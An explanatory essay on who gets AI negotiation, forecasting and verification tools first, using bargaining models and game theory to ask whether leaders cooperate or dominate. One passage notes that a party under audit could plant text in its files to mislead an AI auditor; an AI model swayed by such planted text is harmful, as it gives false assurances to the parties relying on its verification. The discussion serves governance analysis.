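# Who gets AI bargaining, forecasting and verification tools first, and whether cooperation or domination follows

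## What are AI coordination tools, and what does it mean to have them first?

AI coordination tools are AI systems that help people, companies or governments find, make and keep agreements. They do this mainly by negotiating, forecasting events and verifying whether parties are keeping to an agreement. Forecasting systems already rival the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, while negotiation and verification systems are at an earlier stage.

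AI coordination tools attract interest because many deals that would leave everyone better off never happen. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an overview from a charity that gives career advice, cites the political scientist James Fearon on war, the extreme case. Fearon argues that states often fight because they cannot share what they know or cannot make promises that the other side believes, even though some settlement would have left all of them better off. A tool that let them share secrets safely, or easily check that promises were kept, would remove part of that difficulty. It would also strengthen whoever had it, and some actors will have it before others. Here, the leader is the actor that gets a tool first, and the follower is the actor that gets it later or not at all. The question is whether the leader's head start results in agreements that benefit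 both or in terms that the leader dictates.

### The three kinds of tool

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* is part of a 2026 series by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It lists six technologies, roughly in order of how achievable they are today. The first is fast facilitation, in which an AI interviews the members of a group and drafts positions they can all live with. The next three are automated negotiation, cheap arbitration of disputes, and "background networking", which introduces people with reason to deal with each other. The fifth is structured transparency, which would let an AI compare a public institution's claims with its internal records, and the sixth is confidential monitoring and verification. Two other technologies support these: AI delegates, which act for one person or group, and "charter tech", which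 looks for weak points in constitutions, treaties and company rules.

In automated negotiation, each side briefs its own AI delegate. The delegate reads the documents, questions the person it acts for, works out a strategy, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of what that person could lose by pressing for more. A neutral mediator, which is a separate AI run by a trusted third party, works between the delegates. A seller could tell the mediator the lowest price it would accept, which it would never tell the buyer, and the mediator could look for a deal without revealing that price. Forethought suggests practising on small matters, such as setting an office thermostat, because the security that high-stakes talks would need does not exist yet. Results in economic theory also imply that a party will sometimes do best by lying to the mediator, unless everyone accepts the loss of some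 good deals, so Forethought hopes only to make such lies rarely worthwhile.

Forecasting belongs to a neighbouring group in the series, "strategic awareness", but negotiators need it just as much, because they can't judge an offer without some idea of what will happen if they refuse it. The series overview, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes "ambient superforecasting", in which a user types in a question as if into a search engine and gets back a probability as good as a superforecaster's. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A government considering a limit on its missiles might ask how likely its rival is to field a new missile within three years.

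The verification tool is for a party that wants to prove something without showing its files to the other side. Organisations A and B jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of A's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports to both sides what it concluded and whether it thinks A gave it proper access. It then deletes the data. One early use that Forethought proposes, with low confidence, is checking whether documents withheld in a lawsuit really are confidential between lawyer and client.

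### How well they work in 2026

AI has roughly caught up with expert human forecasters on standard forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, though the human baseline dates from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a separate contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That margin is far too small to distinguish from chance, and is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

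Bargaining also requires conditional forecasts, which are harder. A negotiator wants to know what the other side will do *if* we refuse, or *if* we build the weapon anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested such forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted think AI still trails the top superforecasters on these questions. Parties bargaining over AI would also rely on forecasts of AI progress, which are weak too. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

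AI-aided verification has reached the stage of a working prototype. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an auditor that inspects private files inside a sealed computing environment and can answer the other side only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak no more than 80 bits, too little to reveal a 256-bit secret key. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. When deliberately given the wrong paper, the system always answered "no" when asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results.

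But the test was run under lenient conditions. Rowstron emulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to an outside company's model. The party under audit could also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. Doing so would leave a signed record, which might deter a business partner who fears a lawsuit but probably not a hostile state. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a nearly £50 million British government programme, is funding further work on ways for AI agents to deal with one another securely. ARIA expects to open a public testing arena in early 2027.

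The hard part of verifying agreements that limit AI development is finding undeclared data centres, because an auditor can't read files in a building it doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge it technically feasible to monitor declared data centres and to track new chips from the factory. Satellites reliably spot facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. Devices inside the chips might help, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), those that a treaty would need most, such as built-in meters of computing use, are still in research and development.

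### Dividing 100

A small example shows what it would mean for a leader to cooperate or to dominate. Suppose a leader and a follower can divide 100 units of something they both value, such as trade or safety, if they agree. If the talks fail, the leader gets 40 and the follower gets 30. These are their *no-deal outcomes*, and neither will accept less. The *surplus* is how much more they get in total by agreeing, which is 100 minus 70, or 30.

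If they split the surplus equally, each adds 15 to its no-deal outcome, so the leader gets 55 and the follower 45. If the leader can instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the follower gains nothing by refusing 30 or more, so the leader offers 30 (or slightly more, to give the follower a reason to accept) and keeps about 70. The leader could also first use its tools to cut the follower's no-deal outcome from 30 to 10. The surplus would then be 50, and even an equal split would give the leader 65 and the follower 35.

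| Case | No-deal outcomes (leader, follower) | Surplus | Agreement (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 40, 30 | 30 | 55, 45 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer by the leader | 40, 30 | 30 | 70, 30 |
| Equal split after the leader cuts the follower's no-deal outcome | 40, 10 | 50 | 65, 35 |

If *L* and *F* are what the leader and the follower get without a deal, and *s* is the leader's share of the surplus, then a deal gives the leader *L* + *s*(100 − *L* − *F*). A take-it-or-leave-it offer by the leader raises *s* from one half to one. When *s* is one half, the leader gets 50 + (*L* − *F*)/2, so it gains half a unit for each unit by which it lowers the follower's no-deal outcome, even if it bargains no harder.

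A *cooperative outcome* is an agreement that gives each party a real share of the surplus, where the leader has not first worsened the other's no-deal outcome. The equal split at 55 and 45 is one. In a *hegemonic outcome*, the leader takes nearly all the surplus, or worsens the other party's no-deal outcome so that the other party accepts less than before. The other two rows of the table are both hegemonic, though in the last one the follower gets half the surplus and 5 units more than its original no-deal outcome. The surplus in that row is larger only because the pair would get less without a deal, and they still have 100 to divide.

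These definitions leave some room for dispute. "A real share" has no exact threshold. A leader can also reach 65 and 35 less harshly, by finding better alternatives that raise its own no-deal outcome from 40 to 60. The surplus then shrinks to 10, an equal split gives the same 65 and 35, and the outcome counts as cooperative. A follower that looks only at its 35 units may not see much difference, but if the talks collapse, it still has 30 in this case and only 10 in the other.

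### Who has the tools, and when

We can compare four patterns of access. One actor may have the tools alone for the whole period that matters to the bargain. One actor may get them first and others soon after. This is roughly the situation in forecasting, where Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems of forecasting start-ups. Everyone may get the tools at once, for instance because a developer publishes them openly. Or the leader may share them with the follower, in which case, unlike with simultaneous release, the leader can attach conditions or ask for something in return.

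Access can also differ in quality. Forethought lists "earlier and/or better access" among the ways coordination tools could shift the balance of power, and expects that tools that need a lot of computing power will favour the wealthy by default. For example, two governments might both have a negotiating system, but one might run its system on ten times as much hardware.

The advantage of being the only one with a tool depends on the tool. A delegate or a forecasting system works for its holder whether or not the other side has one, or even knows about it. So does charter tech, and Forethought warns that if only a few people have it, it could help someone exploit gaps in an institution's rules, even to stage a coup. The neutral mediator and the confidential auditor are useless until both sides trust them. A follower would be foolish to open its files to an auditor that only the leader understood.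 With verification tools, the leader can monitor the follower from outside, which is ordinary intelligence work, or let the follower inspect the leader, which helps only if the follower believes the result. It is a little unfortunate that forecasting, which one party can use alone, is so far ahead of confidential auditing, which needs both parties' cooperation.

A lead in the tools also differs from a lead in military or economic power. In the example, the leader starts at 40 and the follower at 30 before either uses any tools, and that gap may reflect the leader's army or markets. The tools mostly affect whether the parties find a deal and who gets the surplus. Cutting the follower from 30 to 10 usually takes military or economic pressure, such as sanctions, a blockade or an arms build-up. The tools could help apply that pressure, though. A good forecast could show where it would hurt most,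 and a good negotiating system could win over the follower's other trading partners and leave it with nobody else to deal with.

A country may well gain both leads at once, because the general-purpose models that can bargain can also write software and speed up weapons research. If the country with the best AI then gets 65 units from a negotiation, the cause may be its bargaining skill or its ability to threaten the other side. Evidence about one of these causes is not evidence about the other.

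### Two expectations

One expectation is that the tools will lead to more agreement and less conflict, even if they arrive unevenly. Forethought thinks better coordination could help nations avoid wars, and could let AI developers agree to be cautious when competition would otherwise push them to race. The leader also has a reason to want a deal, since it gets 55 with an equal deal and 40 without one.

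The opposite view is that people with the tools will use them against people without them. 80,000 Hours is hopeful about the tools overall, but accepts that groups with better negotiation or forecasting could gain illegitimate strategic advantages, in the extreme case enough to seize power. It wants wide access for that reason. Forethought shares some of this worry, so it prefers designs that are hard to abuse.

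Both could be right. Suppose that, without the tools, half of all such negotiations fail and the other half end in an equal split of the surplus. On average the leader gets 47.5 and the follower 37.5. If the leader's tools make every negotiation succeed, the pair always has 100 to divide, up from an average of 85. But if the leader takes the whole surplus, the follower gets 30, and if the leader first cuts the follower's no-deal outcome and then splits the surplus equally, the follower gets 35. In either case there are twice as many agreements as before and the follower is poorer. If the leader doesn't cut the follower's no-deal outcome, the follower gains only if it gets more than a quarter of the surplus, or 7.5 of the 30 units.

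## What does moving first gain in a negotiation?

Moving first can mean making the first offer, committing to a demand before the other side does, or setting up an arrangement that others must join or do without. Making the first offer usually gains little. Committing first can gain nearly the whole surplus if the other side sees the commitment in time and believes it. Setting up an arrangement can leave others worse off than before, even if they join freely.

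### Making the first offer

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of haggling in 1982. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a surplus until one accepts the other's offer. Each round of delay multiplies the value of what they eventually get by a factor *d*, between 0 and 1. At *d* = 0.9, one unit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now, so a higher *d* means more patience.

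Suppose both have the same *d*, and let *x* be the share that a proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The proposer must therefore offer *dx*, and has no reason to offer more. That leaves 1 − *dx*, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives

*x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

The first proposer gets 53% of the surplus at *d* = 0.9 and about 50% at *d* = 0.99. In the earlier 100-unit example, where the surplus was 30, making the first offer at *d* = 0.9 would give the leader 55.8 units instead of 55.

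Even this small gain exists only because the responder has to wait a round before making a counteroffer. If a deal's value to both parties shrinks by 10% a day and they can make one offer a day, the first proposer gets 53%. With a hundred offers a day, the first proposer gets 50.03%. Two AI delegates could trade offers every second, so it would hardly matter which went first.

A difference in patience matters much more. If the first proposer has patience *d*₁ and the other party *d*₂, the same reasoning gives the first proposer

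(1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

| Patience of A and B | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 92% | 91% |

In the last row, A gets over nine-tenths of the surplus no matter who moves first. As rounds get faster, A's share settles at 91%, as long as B still loses value about ten times as fast as A.

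*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes a seller who would accept £50,000 for her house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If the buyer desperately needs somewhere to live and the seller is in no hurry, the price might be £69,000. Parties can also prepare for a long wait. Unions build up strike funds, and Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it confronted the miners' union. Poor countries are typically more eager for a deal than rich ones, and Muthoo thinks this is one reason rich countries do better in trade talks.

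The equal split doesn't depend on taking turns, either. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models two players who choose at the same time how tough to be, where more toughness raises the risk that the talks collapse. Similar players again get half each, and a player who is more afraid of risk gets less.

The take-it-or-leave-it offer that earned the leader 70 units was also a first offer, but it worked because the follower could not make a counter-offer. In Rubinstein's formula, this is like setting *d*₂ to zero, so that the other party gains nothing by waiting and the proposer gets everything. To get that result in practice, a leader has to convince the follower that there will be no second offer.

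### Binding oneself first

A negotiator can gain by being the first to give up the ability to accept a worse deal. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, she has to accept his price, and he gains $4,000.

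This works only if the seller knows about the bet and nobody can undo it. She might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Other commitments are harder to undo. A company can send an agent who has no authority to pay more, at a time when its directors can't meet to change the instructions. Union leaders can raise their members' hopes so high that the leaders would lose their jobs if they came back with less.

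Committing first does not take much intelligence, so a leader with a cleverer negotiating system does not automatically have more power to commit. Schelling doubts that intelligence, wealth or military strength is always an advantage in bargaining, and remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. A party that cannot be reached can also have an advantage, because nobody can tell it in time that the other side has already committed.

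The danger is that both sides will bind themselves to incompatible demands. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each bound by their own letter as soon as they sign it. If the letters cross in the post, neither writer can back down, and there is no sale.

Suppose each side tries to bind itself to a demand for the entire surplus, and each attempt works with probability *q*. Both have a reason to try, because a side that holds back gets nothing anyway if its rival's attempt works, while a side that has bound itself takes everything if its rival's attempt fails. The talks collapse when both attempts work, which happens with probability *q*². That is 25% when *q* is 0.5 and 81% when *q* is 0.9, so better ways of making commitments lead to fewer deals if both sides have them.

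Now suppose only the leader has a good method. Its attempts work 90% of the time and the follower's work 30% of the time, and the two split the surplus equally if both attempts fail. The talks collapse 27% of the time. On average the leader gets 66.5% of the surplus and the follower 6.5%. If the follower catches up and also reaches 90%, each gets 9.5% on average, which is a gain of three percentage points for the follower and a loss of 57 for the leader.

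Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, finds a similar pattern among AI developers who need to build systems that can bargain with each other. He compares them to two friends who want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If one is already at the Bach concert, the other will go there too, but if they choose at the same time, each may end up alone. In a close race, developers may fix how their systems bargain before they see what their rivals have done. Coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and Torges notes that such a developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get what it wants against all rivals and to keep that position.

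In both the crossed letters and the calculation, nobody can back down. People usually can, but they lose something by doing so. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models that loss as depending on what the parties demand. An extreme demand gives the opponent a stronger reason to hold firm than a moderate one, which leaves some room to retreat. In this model, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, even though both are trying to commit.

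People are also less ruthless than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of strangers divide 12 euros. One player proposed a split, and the other could accept or refuse it. If the responder refused, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A selfish responder would demand 10 euros, since the proposer could not do better than the remaining 2, but responders asked for about half or slightly more. When both players could commit at the same time, they again mostly asked for half, and by the late rounds nearly all pairs reached a deal. Without commitments, refusals remained common.

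Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are that people return fair treatment and care about equal opportunity. But the stakes were a few euros, and the players were people acting for themselves. A government might be less generous when negotiating over its security, and an AI delegate told to get as much as possible might not be generous at all.

### Setting up an arrangement that others must join

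Some parties don't need to bind themselves, because they would be better off going ahead without the other side. This power matters most when the parties agree they should cooperate but disagree about how.

In a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that the real dispute in communications was over which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agreements in which nobody can get more without somebody else getting less. Much writing on international cooperation had instead asked why states miss deals that would benefit all of them. In the 100-unit example, a split of 55 and 45 and a split of 70 and 30 are both on the frontier. Efficiency gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and Krasner argued that power decides.

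Krasner's cases fit that answer fairly well. States never agreed on common rules for radio broadcasting across borders or for observing other countries by satellite, where power was unequal and they disagreed about basic principles. They did agree on rules for telecommunications and for dividing the radio spectrum, which no state could settle alone, and those rules changed as the balance of power changed. He also observes that a powerful state may be able to decide who takes part in the talks, who moves first, and what the others stand to lose.

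Such disputes can be milder when negotiators don't know the whole frontier of efficient deals. Torges cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know the frontier go straight to tactics for getting their favourite point on it. Otherwise, they have to explore together, so they may miss some gains but are less likely to end in deadlock. An AI mediator that showed both sides the whole frontier would remove some of that protection against deadlock.

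Krasner's argument concerns how states divide a gain. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that some states join arrangements that leave them worse off. *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (Gruber 1999) attributes this to "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to set up an arrangement that benefits them even if others stay out. Once the arrangement exists, or is sure to exist, the others can no longer keep things as they were, and joining may hurt them less than staying out.

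Suppose countries A, B and C each get 10 units a year from trade. A and B can form a trade bloc, with or without C.

| Situation | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A and B form a bloc | 14 | 13 | 4 | 31 |
| All three form a bloc | 16 | 14 | 7 | 37 |

A and B will go ahead with the bloc whatever C does, since both gain. If C stays outside, it loses customers to the bloc and falls to 4, so it voluntarily joins and gets 7, which is 3 units less than it had before the bloc existed.

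C loses because A and B had already made 4 its alternative to joining, not because it bargained badly. C's entry raises the total from 31 to 37, and C gets half of that surplus of 6. Even if C got all 6, it would only be back at 10. This is a hegemonic outcome as defined earlier, even if A and B meant no harm and never made a threat, because C accepts less than it would have before.

The advantage of moving first depends on whether A and B gain by forming a bloc without C. If each would get only 9 in a bloc of two, they would have no reason to form one, and C could refuse any terms that gave it less than 10.

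*Ruling the World* (Gruber, 2000) applies the idea to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of the 1990s. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004) adds that the founders of Europe's monetary system could deny everyone else the option of keeping the status quo. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber, 1999) claims that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into joining NAFTA, but that they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it. Canada already had a free-trade agreement with the United States and stood to lose its special position if Mexico got one too.

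It is hard to prove that a government joined for this reason, because governments sign agreements they regret as well as ones they like. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, proposed trade talks with Washington in 1990. He may have wanted free trade or feared being at a disadvantage to Canada. NAFTA illustrates the logic either way, but it is weaker evidence of how often governments join for this reason.

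### What the weaker party can do

C can look for allies. Suppose B and C could make 25 units in a pact without A. C could offer B 15, more than the 14 B gets in the bloc of three, and keep 10. A would probably respond with a better offer to B, so B might gain more from this contest than C.

An essay by the economist Adam Posen in Foreign Affairs (2018) similarly argues that the United States can't force a country to join the economic order it leads, only make membership more attractive than staying outside. If it threatens to expel members too often or too arbitrarily, Posen argues, the others will fear for their own position and band together. That risk limits a leader that keeps using its power against members, but it may not help a country facing a single choice about whether to join.

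Scholars disagree about how often weaker states unite. Older balance-of-power theories predict that they will resist strong states rather than join their institutions. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's account of why they join but disagrees with his explanation of why such resistance has declined.

Waiting can also help a country, particularly one that expects to grow stronger. *Trading privileges for support* (2019) looks at how institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund adapt as China and India rise, with established powers offering them privileges in return for support. But by waiting, C would lose 3 units for each year it stayed outside the bloc. If it held out for four years and then got terms worth 10, it would need another four years to recover the loss. The problem of patience arises again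 here, because a poor country may not be able to bear those losses.

A country can instead join now and try to improve the terms later. Gruber points out that Europe's monetary arrangements, like many others, left considerable room to change the original terms.

The last option is to build an alternative. If C found partners outside the bloc that would give it 8 units, the surplus from joining would shrink from 6 to 2, and an equal split would give C 9 units instead of 7, even though C never used the alternative.

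### Which advantages AI tools would increase

AI tools would do little for the party that makes the first offer, because they shorten the time between offers. Their effect on patience is less clear. An AI delegate is cheap to run and never gets tired, so it makes long talks cheaper and easier to sustain, but it doesn't help a country that will be short of food or fuel until it reaches a deal. With a good forecast, the party that gets the tools first could learn when a rival's reserves will run out and build up its own in time. But if it expects rivals to catch up within months, it has a reason to hurry, and hurrying reduces its share.

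An AI delegate could be an ideal version of Schelling's agent if its instructions stayed fixed, but the leader can rewrite them in seconds, and the follower knows it. The leader would have to lock the instructions and let the follower verify that they are locked, perhaps through a confidential auditor like Rowstron's prototype. The auditor could confirm that the delegate will refuse anything under 70 units without revealing the rest of its strategy. A follower that doesn't trust the auditor will assume the leader is bluffing, and if the leader has in fact bound itself, both lose. So the leader gains little from a commitment tool that only it understands. Developers might also bind their systems by accident. Torges warns that training could fix an AI system's idea of an acceptable deal before it meets its counterpart.

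AI seems most likely to increase a first mover's power to set up an arrangement. Forming a bloc takes many separate negotiations, and a government with good AI delegates could hold them all at once, with terms suited to each partner, before outsiders had organised a response. It would not need the outsiders to trust its tools. An early lead could matter a lot here, because excluded countries with equally good tools could form their own coalition just as quickly.

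The arrangement that others join could also be a shared set of tools. Torges suggests that developers might all adopt one outside company's bargaining module simply because it works well. Whoever designed such a module, or a verification system that most countries used, could influence which of the efficient deals its users reached. No AI system has yet played this role in relations between states. But if a leader built a bloc this way, a follower that got the same tools a year later would be in C's position, bargaining from 4 units instead of 10.

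## Does knowing more make a negotiator stronger?

Knowing more usually makes a negotiator stronger if the other side doesn't find out. If it does, it may act differently, which can leave the better-informed party worse off than if it had known less. Forecasting is the most advanced AI coordination tool, so a leader's earliest advantage may well be knowledge, such as how little the follower would accept or what it will do if the talks fail.

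### Why free information can hurt

Someone who decides alone never loses by getting free information, because they can ignore it. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. As Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) restate his theorem in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, if there are finitely many possibilities, one source is at least as good as another exactly when adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. For example, a weather forecast is at least as useful as the same forecast with a tenth of its answers scrambled, whether you are planning a picnic or a harvest.

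Ignoring information does not protect you from an opponent who reacts to what you know. *I Don't Want to Know !* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that extra information can help both players, help only the one who receives it, help only the other, or hurt both. In one of the paper's games, a card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses the colour aloud, then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

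When neither player has seen the card, the second always contradicts the first, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. The same rules determine the outcome when only one player has seen the card and the other knows this.

| Who has seen the card | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first | $2 | $2 |
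| Only the second | $1 | $4 |

If only the first player has seen the card, the second copies the first's guess, and each ends up a dollar worse off than if neither had seen it. The first player could promise to guess at random, but the second would have no reason to believe the promise. If only the second player has seen the card, that player copies a right guess and contradicts a wrong one, and gains at the first player's expense.

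In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who gets it, as long as both start from the same beliefs. In a large class of games, more information helps every player. *Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) proves that this happens when, given the information, a single outcome is best for all the players. Two ships trying not to collide are in this position, so better radar helps both. The condition is also necessary in a sense, because for any range of payoffs that leaves the players something to disagree about, there is a game in which somebody does better with less information.

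Dividing 100 units does not meet that condition, because one party prefers a 70–30 split and the other prefers 55–45. It isn't zero-sum either, because both parties lose if the talks fail. So no general theorem settles whether a better-informed bargainer does better, and it depends on the details of the bargain.

### Knowing the follower's minimum

Suppose the leader can make one final offer. The follower's minimum is either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and only the follower knows which. The leader's no-deal outcome is 30. If the leader offers 40, the follower always accepts and the leader keeps 60. If the leader offers 20, it keeps 80 half the time and gets 30 the other half, for an average of 55, so it offers 40.

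If the leader's tools reveal the follower's minimum, the leader offers exactly that and keeps either 80 or 60, an average of 70. The follower's average falls from 40 to 30. The two would have agreed anyway, so the information only moves an average of 10 units from the follower to the leader.

Now suppose the leader's no-deal outcome is 50. Offering 40 still leaves it with 60, but offering 20 now gives it 65 on average, so it offers 20. The follower refuses half the time, and the pair then gets 90 units in total instead of 100. A leader that knows the follower's minimum always gets a deal and averages 70. The follower averages 30 in either case, so the leader keeps the whole gain of 5.

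| Leader's no-deal outcome | Leader knows the minimum? | Chance of a deal | Leader's average | Follower's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | Yes | 100% | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | No | 50% | 65 | 30 |
| 50 | Yes | 100% | 70 | 30 |

American codebreakers supplied this kind of knowledge at the naval talks of the 1920s, and an AI negotiator could get it by reading the follower's internal messages. If the follower suspects this, its one good response is to improve its no-deal outcome. It has no reason to do so if its minimum is 20 and an uninformed leader will offer 40 anyway. But an informed leader offers exactly the follower's minimum, so each unit the follower adds to its no-deal outcome raises the offer by one unit.

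### When the other side knows that you know

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each must swerve or keep going. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A keeps going | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither can predict the other, then in one equilibrium each swerves half the time. They crash in a quarter of their meetings, and each gets an average payoff of 2.

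Now suppose A has a forecasting system that always foresees B's move, and B knows this. If B keeps going, A will foresee it and swerve, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. So B keeps going and gets 4, while A's payoff falls from 2 to 1. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams found the same pattern in five other games with two choices for each player. Brams thought the all-knowing player could escape the paradox if both players could keep making moves and countermoves after their first choice. A later article, *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox cannot be resolved in the ordinary form of the game, where each player chooses once.

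A does better if B knows nothing about the system. B then still swerves half the time, and A always makes the best reply, earning 4 when B swerves and 1 when B drives straight, for an average of 2.5. B also averages 2.5 because the two never crash, so the forecast helps both drivers, but only while B is unaware of it.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, disputes the claim that information can hurt its holder. The usual comparison is between a game in which A has no forecast and a game in which A has one and B knows it. These are different games, because B's knowledge has changed as well as A's. Neyman argues that both situations should be treated as parts of one larger game. In that larger game, if only one player's information improves, that player is never worse off.

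Chicken can illustrate the larger game. Suppose B thinks A has the system with probability *r*. If B keeps going instead of swerving, it gains 3 when A has the system and, at worst, loses 1 when A doesn't, because A may keep going too. So B is sure to keep going if 3*r* is more than 1 − *r*, which means *r* is above one quarter. A then gets 1 whether it has the system or not. When *r* is below one quarter, there is an equilibrium in which B still swerves half the time, and A gets 2.5 with the system and 2 without it.

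Neyman is right that the system never makes A worse off, given what B believes. But B's suspicion leaves A a full unit worse off, even if A never bought a system. Governments can't easily separate having a powerful forecaster from having a reputation for one, since budgets and benchmark results are often public. So for a government deciding whether to buy one openly, the relevant comparison is between two different games.

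A reputation for good forecasts can also be useful. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) identify eight games in which a player who predicts well enough, and whose opponent knows it, brings about an outcome that both rank first or second. One of these games fits a treaty in which country Q can comply or cheat and country P can relax or stand guard. Each country's outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Q's number listed first.

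| | P relaxes | P stands guard |
|---|---|---|
| Q complies | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Q cheats | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

Without forecasts, no pair of choices is stable. If P relaxes, Q wants to cheat. P then wants to stand guard, which makes Q want to comply, and P then wants to relax again. If we treat the rankings as scores, each country averages 2.5.

Suppose P predicts Q's choice correctly with probability *p* and acts on its prediction. Complying then gives Q 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and cheating gives it *p* + 4(1 − *p*). Complying is better for Q whenever *p* is above one half. At 90% accuracy, Q complies and gets 2.9, and P gets 3.7. The threshold rises with the payoff from cheating a relaxed partner. If that payoff were 9 instead of 4, P would have to be right at least 78% of the time.

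In Chicken, A's best response to an aggressive move is to give way, so A's foresight gives its opponent a reason to be aggressive. In the treaty game, by contrast, P's best response to cheating is to stand guard, so P's foresight leaves the other side with nothing to gain by cheating. Brams and Kilgour think that one side's predictions helped to settle both the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the 2015 dispute between Iran and Israel over Iran's nuclear programme. These interpretations were made after the event, and they depend on how one ranks each government's preferences.

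### Choosing not to know

If knowledge can be a weakness, a negotiator may gain by openly refusing it. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people understand this. Players A and B each demanded a share of 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands came to more than 100. B first chose whether to see A's demand before responding. If B sees a demand for 99, B's best response is to demand the remaining 1, so A can safely ask for nearly everything. If B has refused to look, a large demand is risky for A, and an equal split is the natural solution.

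When A knew whether B had chosen to look, fewer than 40% of the B players initially refused to look, but more than 85% refused by the end of 15 rounds. The average refusal rate was 70.7%. When A did not know B's choice, only 18.2% refused, and most players chose to look from the start. People apparently see the advantage of information at once but need practice to learn that ignorance can help them.

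In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) similarly found that participants understood that turning down information could make their partner more cooperative. They showed pairs of people two games and let each person choose whether to find out, for free, which one they were playing. Each person's partner learned of that choice before the game began.

In both experiments, the experimenters guaranteed that people who chose ignorance stayed ignorant, but governments have no such guarantee. A leader could promise not to run its forecasting system on the follower and then secretly do so. The follower would therefore need a way to verify that the leader was keeping its promise, as with an AI delegate's locked instructions.

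### Tough offers make the other side want to learn

A leader's behaviour can also affect how much the follower chooses to learn. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a leader who makes one final offer, but the follower can first spend resources to find out how well it would do in a war. States do this with secret exercises and weapons tests. The leader can't see whether the follower has learned anything.

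Suppose the leader's no-deal outcome is 40 and the follower's is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50, averaging 30. If the follower doesn't know its own figure, it will accept 30, so the leader offers 30 and keeps 70. But that offer leaves the follower indifferent between accepting and refusing, which is when new information is most likely to change its decision. If the follower expected to get 45 from the deal, almost nothing it could learn would lead it to refuse.

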